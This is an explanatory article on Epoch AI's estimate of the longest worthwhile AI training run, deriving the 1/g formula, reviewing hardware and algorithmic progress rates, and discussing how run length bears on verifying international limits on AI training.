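# The longest worthwhile AI training run, for open developers and for secret programs

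## What does it mean for a training run to be too long?

The longest worthwhile training run is an estimate of the most time a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) should spend training a single model. Chips keep getting faster for the same price, and researchers keep finding training methods that need less computation for the same result. A developer who trains for years is stuck with old chips and methods, and past some point a rival who started later with newer ones will have a better model by the same day. *The longest training run*, written by Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Owen Dudney and Anson Ho for Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on trends in AI, turned this observation into a formula in August 2022. At recent rates of progress, the formula gives a limit of about nine months.

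The estimate is also relevant to international agreements to limit AI training, which several groups have proposed. Working out what a state could train on hidden chips in breach of such an agreement requires an assumption about how long the state would let the training run.

### What a training run consumes

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. To train the model, the developer passes data through it, measures the errors, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind, and its length (L) is the calendar time from start to finish. If the developer pauses to repair a machine and resumes from a saved copy, that is still one run, and the repair time counts towards its length.

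The work consists of arithmetic, so the natural measure of a run's size is the number of operations in it. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed. The usual yardstick for speed is the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers; a stock of other chips with the speed of 100 H100s amounts to 100 H100-equivalents. No chip sustains its peak speed in training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the training actually uses. The size of a run is then a plain product:

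total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long sixteen H100s would take to train a model at 50% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They would perform 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and the same sixteen chips would need about 200 years to reach 10^26. Developers reach such totals mainly by adding chips. Twice as many chips can perform the same number of operations in half the time, so developers can choose, within limits, how long a run lasts, and it makes sense to ask which length is best.

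A developer who spends a dollar on chips today can't spend it on next year's better chips. In its 2025 update of the estimate, Epoch AI treats this as an opportunity cost of every chip purchase. The relevant quantity is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys.

A run also needs a recipe, which covers the design of the model, the selection and preparation of the data, the procedure for adjusting the parameters, and the way the work is spread over many chips. Better recipes reach the same capability with fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the required computation falls. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example that at a factor of about three a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Raw FLOP is therefore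 a poor measure for comparing runs from different years. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the FLOP by the efficiency of the recipe.

The recipe matters for run length because developers settle most of it before they begin. Sevilla and colleagues assume that it is "more or less fixed at the beginning of training". The history of scaling laws, the empirical rules for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, shows why this matters. Kaplan and colleagues published such a rule in 2020, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with one that balanced model size and data quantity differently and got more from the same computation. A developer who had begun a four-year run in 2020 would have chosen the size of its model by a rule that the field abandoned halfway through the run. The assumption is only approximate, though. Developers may be able to adopt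 some improvements partway, which would reduce the disadvantage of starting early.

### Why a later start can win

Suppose two developers have the same budget and the same deadline, three years from now. Suppose also that progress continues at the rates in Epoch AI's update, where price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold.

The early starter buys its chips today and trains for the full three years. If one unit is the effective compute those chips provide in one year with today's recipe, the early starter ends with 3 units.

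The late starter waits two years before spending its money. By then the same sum buys 1.35 × 1.35 = 1.82 times the computing speed, and the newest training recipe gets 3 × 3 = 9 times as much out of each operation. One year of training then yields 1.82 × 9 = 16.4 units of effective compute. By the deadline, the late starter has spent the same amount as the early starter and trained for a third as long, but its training run has used more than five times as much effective compute.

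Most of that advantage comes from algorithms. If only chips had improved, the late starter would have ended with 1.82 units to the early starter's 3, so waiting two years would have been a mistake.

Waiting can also go too far. A developer who started one month before the deadline would have chips and algorithms that were together about 59 times better than today's, but would train for only a twelfth of a year and finish with roughly 4.9 units. The best starting date is somewhere in between. Chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 a year, or about 12% a month. A developer with 36 months left would lose less than 3% of its training time by waiting another month, so it should wait. A developer with three months left would lose a third, so it should already have started. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the monthly improvement exceeds the share of training time lost,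 and the longest worthwhile run is the length at which the two are equal.

Developers seldom work to a fixed date, and many would wait a little longer for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues answer that the result doesn't depend on a deadline. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the most compute-intensive model released will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length, even if nobody there calculated it. This answer seems sound for competitors with similar budgets. It is weaker when budgets differ greatly, because a laboratory with ten times the chips of its nearest rival can choose its run length badly and still release the most compute-intensive model.

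### Yearly factors and growth rates

Writers on AI progress express the same trend as a yearly factor (3x a year), a doubling time, or a growth rate. Calculations about run length use the growth rate, g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. For hardware, 1.35x a year gives g_H = ln 1.35 = 0.30. For algorithms, 3x a year gives g_S = ln 3 = 1.10, where S stands for software.

Converting yearly factors to growth rates is useful because growth rates can be added instead of multiplied. Hardware and algorithms together improve by 1.35 × 3 = 4.05x a year, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40. Growth rates also make it easy to calculate progress over part of a year. After t years, a trend with growth rate g has multiplied its quantity by e^(gt), so half a year of progress at 3x a year gives a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.73.

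Growth rates here compound continuously, so a rate of 1.10 means tripling each year, an increase of 200% rather than 110%. The gap between the growth rate and the annual percentage increase is small for slow trends (a rate of 0.30 means 1.35x a year, a 35% increase) and widens as growth gets faster. The growth rate equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the doubling time in years. Sevilla and colleagues, for instance, started from a doubling time of 2.46 years for hardware price-performance, which gives g_H = 0.28.

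### Too long to be worth it, but not impossible

A training run can technically last two years, or five. A developer can stop at any point, save the parameters and the state of the training procedure, and carry on later, even on different hardware. Breakdowns make long runs slower, more laborious and more expensive, but they do not set a maximum length. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose developers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a stretch because they repeatedly had to find and fix faults by hand.

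Epoch AI describes runs longer than about nine months as "sub-optimal". A developer who exceeds that length still gets a working model, quite possibly a very capable one, but the same money could have produced a stronger model by the same date.

The limit on run length binds only developers who would gain by waiting. A secret program, meaning AI development that a state hides in breach of an agreement it has joined, has less reason to wait if the state can no longer buy chips, because it then gains nothing from cheaper hardware and can hope only for better training methods. People worried about such a program also care little whether it used its resources efficiently. Agreements of this kind set a threshold for the absolute amount of training, and a run that takes three inefficient years to cross it has still crossed it. They need to know how much effective compute the program could accumulate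 by a given date, and the best run length matters because it gives the upper end of that amount.

### Why inspectors need a run length

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. The agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, which the proposal defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

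Parties that distrust one another would want to check compliance, but a limit on total FLOP is awkward to check from outside. Inspectors can find chips, count them and look up their speed on a data sheet, but to work out total FLOP they also need to know how long the chips ran. The proposals differ in which unit they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that drafters can set a threshold either as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP/s). Multiplying the speed by the length of the run gives the total.

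*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates the smallest number of chips that could break a FLOP limit by dividing the limit by the number of operations one chip performs in a day, then by the number of days the run may last. For one-year runs on fully used H100s, Shavit finds that about 10 chips would have sufficed for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 82 for Google's later PaLM, while a projected model of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP would take some 412,000. The one-year duration is a convention, and using three months instead would make each of these numbers four times as large.

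The assumed maximum length of a training run matters less for chips declared to inspectors than for undeclared ones. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors regularly examine a random sample of each owner's declared chips. An owner who stretches a forbidden run over a longer period needs fewer chips, but each chip is more likely to be inspected during the run. These effects nearly cancel, and Shavit estimates that the owner's chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5%. Undeclared chips are never sampled, so a longer run doesn't carry this added risk, and the estimate of what a hidden stock can do depends directly on the assumed length.

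Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s, partly because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, which they judge "somewhat impractical". With 32 chips it would take one year and with 128 three months, while a violator prepared to wait four years could manage with eight. Whether a limit of 16 is safe therefore depends on how long a violator would be willing to train. Inspectors who underestimate that time will overlook small stocks that are enough for a banned run, while overestimating it will lead them to spend effort on stocks that could never deliver much in practice.

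## How is the longest worthwhile run calculated?

Delaying the start of a run is worthwhile as long as the gain from progress exceeds the loss of training time, and calculus turns this rule into a formula for the longest worthwhile run. The derivation is simplest when only chips improve. Growing budgets and better algorithms then enter the formula in the same way.

### When only chips improve

Sevilla and colleagues start with a developer who has a fixed sum of money and a deadline T, and who must choose a date S on which to buy chips and begin training. Price-performance grows exponentially:

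H(t) = H₀ · e^(g_H·t)

Here H₀ is price-performance at date zero. The developer keeps the same chips until the deadline, so by then each dollar has paid for

F(S) = H(S) · (T − S)

operations. A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best date the two effects cancel, and a slightly later start neither raises nor lowers the total. The derivative of F with respect to S is then zero:

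dF/dS = H(S) · [g_H · (T − S) − 1] = 0

Since H(S) is never zero, the bracket must be, which gives T − S = 1/g_H. With more time than that left, the bracket is positive and waiting helps. With less, it is negative and waiting hurts, so the solution is a maximum. The best run length is

L = 1/g_H

The length of the longest worthwhile run doesn't depend on H₀, the deadline or the size of the budget, so a developer with a million dollars should train for as long as one with a billion.

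At the 2022 estimate of g_H = 0.281, the best run length is 3.6 years. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with a $1 billion budget, a 2030 deadline and chips that deliver about 63 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2022. At full utilisation, a developer who bought chips in 2022 and ran them for eight years would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 operations. Buying in 2029 and training for one year would yield 1.4 × 10^28. Buying in mid-2026, the best date, would yield 2.5 × 10^28.

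### Adding budgets and algorithms

Budgets also grow, so a developer who waits may have more to spend. Sevilla and colleagues had found that the computation used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31. They subtracted the part due to better chips and attributed the rest to spending, which gives g_I = 1.31 − 0.281 = 1.03, or budgets that grow 2.8-fold a year.

The estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Hernandez and Brown, who measured a 44-fold fall in the computation needed for a given result over seven years. That makes g_S = ln 44 / 7 = 0.541, or 1.7x a year.

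Both trends multiply the output of the run. If A(S) is the efficiency of the best recipe at the start date and I(S) the budget, effective compute at the deadline is

E(S) = A(S) · I(S) · H(S) · (T − S)

Growth rates add, so the derivation goes through as before, with the sum in place of g_H:

L = 1/(g_H + g_I + g_S)

A trend that doesn't apply to a particular developer simply leaves the sum. The 2022 inputs give four results:

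| What improves while the developer waits | Total growth rate | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years (14.6 months) |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The 14.6 months in the second row are the source of the "14-15 months" at the head of the article.

Budgets have the largest effect of the three trends, and the estimate of their growth is probably too high. The computation in a training run can grow because developers buy better chips, spend more, or train for longer. Sevilla and colleagues ignored the growth in training time, which they believed to be small, so their estimate of budget growth, g_I, includes it. Epoch AI later measured the growth in training time at 1.4x a year for the largest language models since 2020. Removing it from g_I lengthens the best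 run from 9.1 to about 12 months if the calculation includes only chips and budgets, and from 6.5 to about 8 months if it includes all three trends.

The estimate for algorithmic progress, by contrast, is probably too low. Hernandez and Brown used data from image recognition and published before most of the work on scaling laws. Sevilla and colleagues call this input the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspect that some kinds of algorithmic progress have been faster, which would make the best run shorter.

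### Adding chips during the run

The calculation so far assumes that the developer buys all its chips on the first day. The developer could instead move the run to a larger or newer set of chips partway through. This doesn't help if the budget is fixed, because a dollar spent on any date other than the single best one buys fewer operations by the deadline. With a growing budget, switching helps a good deal, since the developer can spend new money as it comes in.

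Sevilla and colleagues split the output into the work of the initial chips and the work of the chips that the developer adds later:

F(S) = H(S) · I(S) · (T − S) + ∫ H(u) · I′(u) · (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives at date u. It buys chips with price-performance H(u), which then work for the remaining time T − u. A later start changes both terms. The first changes at the rate H(S)·I(S)·[(g_H + g_I)·(T − S) − 1], by the same steps as before. The integral shrinks, because it now begins later, at the rate H(S)·I(S)·g_I·(T − S). When the two are added, the terms with g_I cancel:

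dF/dS = H(S) · I(S) · [g_H · (T − S) − 1] = 0

The best length is again 1/g_H, or 3.6 years, and the growth of budgets does not affect it. A dollar that reaches the developer six months before the deadline buys the same chips, and they work for the same six months, whether the run began one year earlier or three. A developer that starts early can still use all its future money, and only has to spend the money already in hand on older chips.

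Commenters on the post by Sevilla and colleagues disagreed about how easily developers can do this in practice. One argued that an existing run can benefit from new hardware nearly as much as a new run can. Another replied that chip generations differ in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle quickly, and that the best shape for a model depends on all of these. A half-trained model moved to new chips would then use them less efficiently than a model designed for them. The equation leaves out this loss, so 3.6 years is the length for a developer who can add new chips without losing efficiency.

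### Chips can change but the recipe cannot

For almost four years, the article had no result for a developer who adds chips during the run while algorithms also improve. Sevilla and colleagues added one on 18 May 2026 and credited it to Sebastian DeLorenzo. In this case, the developer can buy chips at any time but keeps the training recipe from the first day. Effective compute is therefore the total output from the previous case multiplied by A(S), the recipe's efficiency at the start.

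When A(S) multiplies the output, the condition for the best start date gains one term:

g_S · (total operations / initial speed) + g_H · L − 1 = 0

The new term is the gain from a better recipe, and it applies to every operation in the run, including those on chips that the developer has yet to buy. With G = g_H + g_I, working out the integral gives

total operations / initial speed = L + g_I · (e^(G·L) − 1 − G·L) / G²

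Putting this into the condition and collecting terms produces the published equation:

(1 + g_S/G) · g_H · L + (g_S · g_I / G²) · (e^(G·L) − 1) = 1

Two special cases confirm the equation. If algorithms don't improve (g_S = 0), it reduces to g_H·L = 1, the earlier result for a developer who adds chips. If budgets don't grow (g_I = 0), it becomes (g_H + g_S)·L = 1, the formula for chips and algorithms.

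L appears both on its own and in an exponent, so algebra can't isolate it, but trial values soon find it. With the 2022 inputs, G is 1.311 and the equation reads

0.397 · L + 0.324 · (e^(1.311·L) − 1) = 1

The left side is 0.92 at L = 0.80 and 1.09 at L = 0.90. At L = 0.85 it is 0.337 + 0.664 = 1.001, so the solution is just below 0.85 years, or about 10.2 months.

The 10.2-month result falls between the 6.5 months for a developer who can't add chips during the run and the 14.6 months for one whose budget doesn't grow. The developer can start earlier than in the first case because it can still spend future money on chips for the run. It should start later than in the second because chips bought after the start perform about 40% of the run's operations, all using the recipe chosen at the start. A better recipe is therefore worth more to a developer that expects to add more chips later.

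The result also bears on the nine-month figure from the 2025 update, which Epoch AI calculated without rising budgets, reasoning that developers can probably add new chips during a run. Leaving budgets out is correct if algorithms don't improve. But if they do, and the developer keeps the training recipe it started with, rising budgets still shorten the best run. With the 2022 inputs, leaving them out overstates the best run's length by more than four months.

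### Corrections, and the numbers still in circulation

Sevilla and colleagues have corrected the article twice. On 22 September 2022 they fixed an error in the case of chips and budgets, and on 28 June 2023 they fixed the case with all three trends, after a reader, Nick Gabrieli, noticed a mistake. The old calculation for that case used 3.84 for the growth of budgets, while the rest of the article used 1.03. This gave a total growth rate of 4.66 and a best length of 2.52 months instead of the correct 6.5 months. An older copy of the article is still online with 2.52 months in its tables.

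The current version has the right tables, but some of the surrounding text is outdated. The summary still gives a limit of less than three months for developers who can't upgrade their chips, and the conclusion still gives a range of 2.5 months to 3.6 years. According to the tables, that range should begin at 6.5 months. For developers who can upgrade, the text gives a range of 1.2 to 3.6 years, which should begin at 10.2 months now that 2026 has been added.

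*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique that grew out of a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI researchers, uses the same formula with a later, higher estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. It therefore lists different figures, 9.96 months for chips and algorithms and 5.4 months for all three trends.

### How much a developer loses by missing the best length

A maximum can be a sharp peak or a broad hill, and for this one a short calculation settles which. For a run of length L that ends at T, effective compute is proportional to L · e^(−g·L), where g is the total growth rate. Let x be the actual length divided by the best length, 1/g. Dividing the output at x by the output at the best length leaves

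relative output = x · e^(1 − x)

Neither g nor the deadline appears in this expression, so the same percentages apply to every row of the scenario table. The last two columns below apply them to the case of chips and algorithms, where the best length is 14.6 months. The lag is how many months sooner a developer with ideal timing would have reached the same effective compute.

| Actual length / best length | Effective compute, relative to the best | Run length | Lag |
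|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 3.7 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 | 82% | 7.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 | 100% | 14.6 months | none |
| 1.5 | 91% | 21.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 74% | 29.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 41% | 43.8 months | 13.2 months |

Any run length between about 9 and 22 months comes within 10% of the maximum, and a developer who misses the best length by a fifth in either direction loses only about 2%. The loss from missing the best length is even smaller when the developer can add chips during the run. With the 2022 inputs, a run of twice the best length then reaches 78% of the maximum, and one of three times the best length reaches 52%.

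A lag of four or five months may be reason enough for a company in a close race to avoid a 29-month run, but an inspector should not rule out such a run on that basis. When a reader asked why the result should be public, a co-author replied in the comments on the post by Sevilla and colleagues that it reduces the chance of being unpleasantly surprised by a very capable model trained for years in secret. The formula supports this only weakly, because in the case where chips and algorithms improve, a three-year run still delivers 57% of the most that the same money could have achieved by that date.

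### Does the result depend on a deadline?

The derivation fixes the deadline and maximizes computation. Besides the argument from competition between laboratories, a method much older than the article gives the same length without a deadline.

In December 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, fixed the amount of work and asked how to finish it soonest. They wrote the paper at the Steward Observatory of the University of Arizona and note that it took them two days. Suppose a calculation would take N years on a computer bought today. After a wait of s years, a new computer could do it in N · e^(−g·s) years, so the work ends at

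s + N · e^(−g·s)

years from now. This total is smallest when its derivative, 1 − g·N·e^(−g·s), is zero, which means that N · e^(−g·s) = 1/g. The left side is the time the new computer spends on the calculation. So the best run again lasts 1/g, although nobody has set a deadline.

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, and calculated that the longest worthwhile run is 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's computer is best started a year later, when it would take 26 months and finish more than three months sooner than if started today. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on pitfalls in computer simulation, describes the same problem as a race between a group that starts at once and a group that waits for a faster machine, and finds the same threshold of 2.17 years.

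The two versions differ for small jobs. With a fixed deadline, the best length is 1/g, and a shorter run achieves less. With a fixed amount of work, a job that would take less than 1/g today should start immediately, while a larger job should wait until it would take exactly 1/g. In this second version no sensible run is longer than 1/g but many are shorter, which fits the idea of a longest worthwhile run better than the original derivation does.

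Most developers have neither a firm deadline nor a fixed amount of work. An Epoch AI researcher, commenting later on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, said that developers weigh the improvement they still see in the model against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. This impatience shortens runs, so 1/g is still an upper bound.

### Progress in steps

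The price-performance of Nvidia's chips jumps with each new generation rather than improving a little every day. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge this in a note and expect their conclusions to hold roughly, with the best length changing now and then by a few months. Epoch AI likewise doesn't expect jumps in chips or algorithms to change its 2025 result substantially. Neither provides a calculation to support this. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* objects that new chips appear only every one to two years. Most runs are shorter than that, so a developer who delayed the start by a few weeks would usually train on the same chips for less time.

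Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and brings two years of progress at once, a jump of 75% at the 2022 rate. If only chips improve, the developer should always buy on a release date, since waiting between releases gains nothing. The best run then lasts between 2.7 and 4.7 years, depending on when the releases fall relative to the deadline, compared with 3.6 years under smooth progress. If algorithms also improve, and do so smoothly, the range is 6 to 22 months, compared with 14.6 months when chips improve smoothly too.

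That second case gives an average of about 17 months across all possible deadlines, so the assertion is roughly right for the field. It is too optimistic for an individual developer, because the best length can shift by eight months, and a developer who buys just before a release gets chips little more than half as good as those on sale a few weeks later.

### Uncertain progress

Sevilla and colleagues also assume that the developer knows how fast chips, budgets and algorithms will improve. They cite an idea from portfolio theory that someone unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. Uncertainty would then shorten training runs, and the calculated lengths would be too long. They don't model this effect, which they say is beyond the scope of the article.

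Economists have built such models for other investments. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) describes a literature, dating back to 1984, in which a firm that doesn't know when a better technology will arrive has reason to delay buying the current one. In the paper's own model, a firm always requires a higher return before investing in the existing technology than it would if nothing better could appear. However, much of this effect comes from the prospect of improvement, which the formula for run length already includes.

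Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires holding the expected improvement constant. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) does this in a model of when companies should adopt AI. If the range of possible outcomes widens around the same average, waiting becomes more valuable, because a company that waits can see the outcome first and decline to invest if it is poor. The value of committing at once stays the same. Tewari is a venture investor and the model is about using AI rather than training it, but the logic is standard.

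It carries over only in part, because a developer that will train a model anyway gains little from the right to decline. Suppose price-performance changes randomly and independently each month, with the same average growth as before. The expected percentage gain from waiting another month is then the same as under smooth progress, whatever has happened so far. A developer who wants the highest expected output should therefore still start 1/g before the deadline.

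Uncertainty about the growth rate itself does make a difference. If the total rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2, waiting two years multiplies the output per month of training by either 2.2 or 11, an average of 6.6. A developer who assumed the middle rate of 0.8 would expect only 5.0 and would start too early. News can have a similar effect, since a developer that learns a new chip is about to be released has a good reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues are therefore probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has estimated its size, and for some kinds of uncertainty it is zero.

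### Renting, resale and electricity

A developer who rents chips pays by the hour, so the same budget buys the same number of operations whether it rents 1,000 chips for a hundred days or 100,000 chips for one day. The length of the run then doesn't matter, but a later run is cheaper because rents fall as chips improve. In theory, the best plan is to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous number of chips very briefly. Sevilla and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that their model does not apply to a renter who needs only a small part of the available capacity. They set the case aside because they are interested in the largest models, whose developers often own their chips. Their claim is therefore limited to those developers, and the objection still holds for everyone else.

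Even a renter with unlimited access to chips couldn't make a run arbitrarily short. Training processes data in batches, and the developer has to update the parameters after one batch before starting the next. Within a batch, the model's layers also have to run in sequence. With more chips, each one does less of the calculation and spends more of its time exchanging results. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month runs with the technology of the time and found that utilisation begins to fall noticeably above about 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above about 10^31 FLOP are infeasible. To do the same work in three days, a renter would need thirty times as many chips and would reach these limits at a much smaller total FLOP.

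The formula overstates the difference between owning and renting chips. It counts their full purchase price as the cost of a single run, as if they were worthless afterwards, but a company can use them for its next model or rent them out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) instead counts only the value that the chips lose during the run. At the rate used there, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year and loses about 8% in three months of training. Doubling the length of a run then roughly doubles its cost, as it does for a renter, so an owner would also do best to wait and then train briefly on many chips. The formula is still right for a developer whose money limits how many chips it can hold at one time and who wants all of them for the run. That describes a laboratory attempting its largest model yet fairly well, but not a company that spreads its chips over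 many projects.

Electricity raises a smaller problem, which a reader pointed out in the comments on the post by Sevilla and colleagues. Their formula counts only the purchase of chips, so running them for another year adds no cost. If a year of operation costs a tenth of the purchase price, this cost falls as fast as the price of computing, and the budget has to cover both, then a longer run leaves less money for chips. The best length satisfies L · (1 + 0.1·L) = 1/g, and in the case of chips and algorithms it drops from 14.6 to about 13 months.

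## How fast are chips and algorithms improving, and what limit does that give?

Epoch AI's 2025 update replaced the rates of progress in the original article with newer ones. It puts the improvement in price-performance at 1.35x a year (with a range of 1.25x to 1.47x) and algorithmic progress at 3x a year (2x to 6x). In the formula for chips and algorithms, the central values give

L = 1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1/(0.30 + 1.10) = 0.715 years

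or 8.6 months, six months less than in 2022. Nearly all of the difference comes from algorithms. The growth rate for hardware only went from 0.28 to 0.30, while the one for algorithms doubled from 0.54 to 1.10.

Epoch AI puts the limit at 6.1 to 14.2 months. The upper end is slightly longer than the 13.1 months implied by the published inputs, 1.25x for chips and 2x for algorithms. Rounding probably explains the difference, because an algorithmic rate of 1.86x would give 14.2 months and still round to 2x.

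The update leaves out rising budgets because developers can add new chips during a run, but under DeLorenzo's equation, rising budgets still matter if the recipe stays fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware grew roughly 2.5x a year over the last decade. With that figure and Epoch AI's two rates, the best run lasts 6.8 months for a developer who can add chips and 5.2 months for one who can't. The 8.6-month figure therefore applies to a developer with a flat budget.

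### Chips

Price-performance is the easier rate to measure because chips have published speeds and prices, which Epoch AI collects in a dataset. Other sources give similar rates. Scher and Thiergart use about 1.3x a year, and *From AGI to ASI* gives an average of about 1.5x a year over six decades.

Rental prices offer a rough check. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), compares Google's TPU v3, which cost $8 an hour in 2019 for 420 trillion operations a second, with an H100, which cost about $3.44 an hour in 2024 for 1,979 trillion. The cost of an operation fell 11-fold in five years, or 1.6x a year. However, the H100 runs at half that speed on ordinary 16-bit numbers, which reduces the gain to 5.5-fold, or 1.4x a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. Only developers who can train with less precise numbers without harming the model get the rest of the gain.

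Peak speed also doesn't measure improvements in memory or in the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while the 8-bit computing speed of the installed chips had grown only 2.6x. This comparison is about running models, and training may have gained less.

These differences don't change the limit much. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the limit is 9.1 months when chips improve 1.25x a year and 7.7 months when they improve 1.6x a year.

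### Algorithms

Researchers have to infer the quality of a training recipe from finished models, because no data sheet lists it. They use each model's training computation, capability and release date to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given capability has fallen. Developers often keep the amount of training computation secret. Capability scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

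The figure of 3x a year goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Their statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. Anson Ho has since called this assumption "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for Epoch AI. He reports the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho also gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x for the 3x figure, recalculated on newer data. With that interval, the limit would be anywhere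 from 2.7 to 17 months, a much wider range than in the 2025 update.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the short life of benchmarks by combining 38 of them into one scale and placing 179 models on it. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k · ln F + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of several sizes made with the same recipe. The average is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the computation for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, a year.

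A small error in k changes the answer a lot because k divides the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and with statistical error the range is 1x to 50x. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a number this sensitive to error.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI took an index that averages ten benchmarks and set a threshold at every fifth point. For each threshold, MIRI selected the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate across thresholds is 16x a year. A weighted average, with weights MIRI chose by judgement, is about 60x.

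The rates for single thresholds run from 2x to 30,000x. The 30,000x comes from the 45-point threshold, which Grok-3 reached first using a very large amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that nobody had discovered a vastly better recipe in that week. The median, 16x, is less affected by such cases than the average, so it is the better estimate of the two. Taking other studies into account, MIRI estimates 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable but, when pressed for a forecast, expected the computation needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI and the critic therefore roughly agree that the computation needed to train a model of an existing standard is falling much faster than 3x a year.

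### Lower estimates

Researchers who count individual improvements get much lower rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists the known improvements to the core training method. He sets aside two large ones, the transformer (the design behind current language models) and the corrected scaling law of 2022. He estimates that the other improvements since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. That figure also leaves out better data and methods for handling long texts, so it is more a lower bound on progress than an estimate of the whole. Byrnes says that he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model.

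Byrnes also disputes the apparent agreement around 3x. Besides the 2024 estimate, that agreement rests on a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls by 5x to 10x a year, of which about 3x is due to algorithms. That 3x is for the cost of running a model, and Byrnes attributes it mainly to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation can lower the cost of running models even if training a new frontier model becomes no cheaper.

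He objects that Amodei's guess probably counts some progress twice. Suppose a company's utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They may record a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, although an outside observer would see only that the company has bought more chips and uses them as well as before. The formula for run length adds the rates of hardware and algorithmic improvement, so counting the same progress in both would make the limit too short.

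Measuring the total cost of training avoids this problem, because the formula needs only the sum of the two rates. Byrnes gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a public project called nanochat matched its performance for $73. The cost fell almost 600-fold, which implies a total growth rate of 0.91 per year and a limit of 13 months. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better training methods 5x, software tuned to the chips 2.5x and better data 8x. The example covers one very small model by current standards, and a large run may have gained more.

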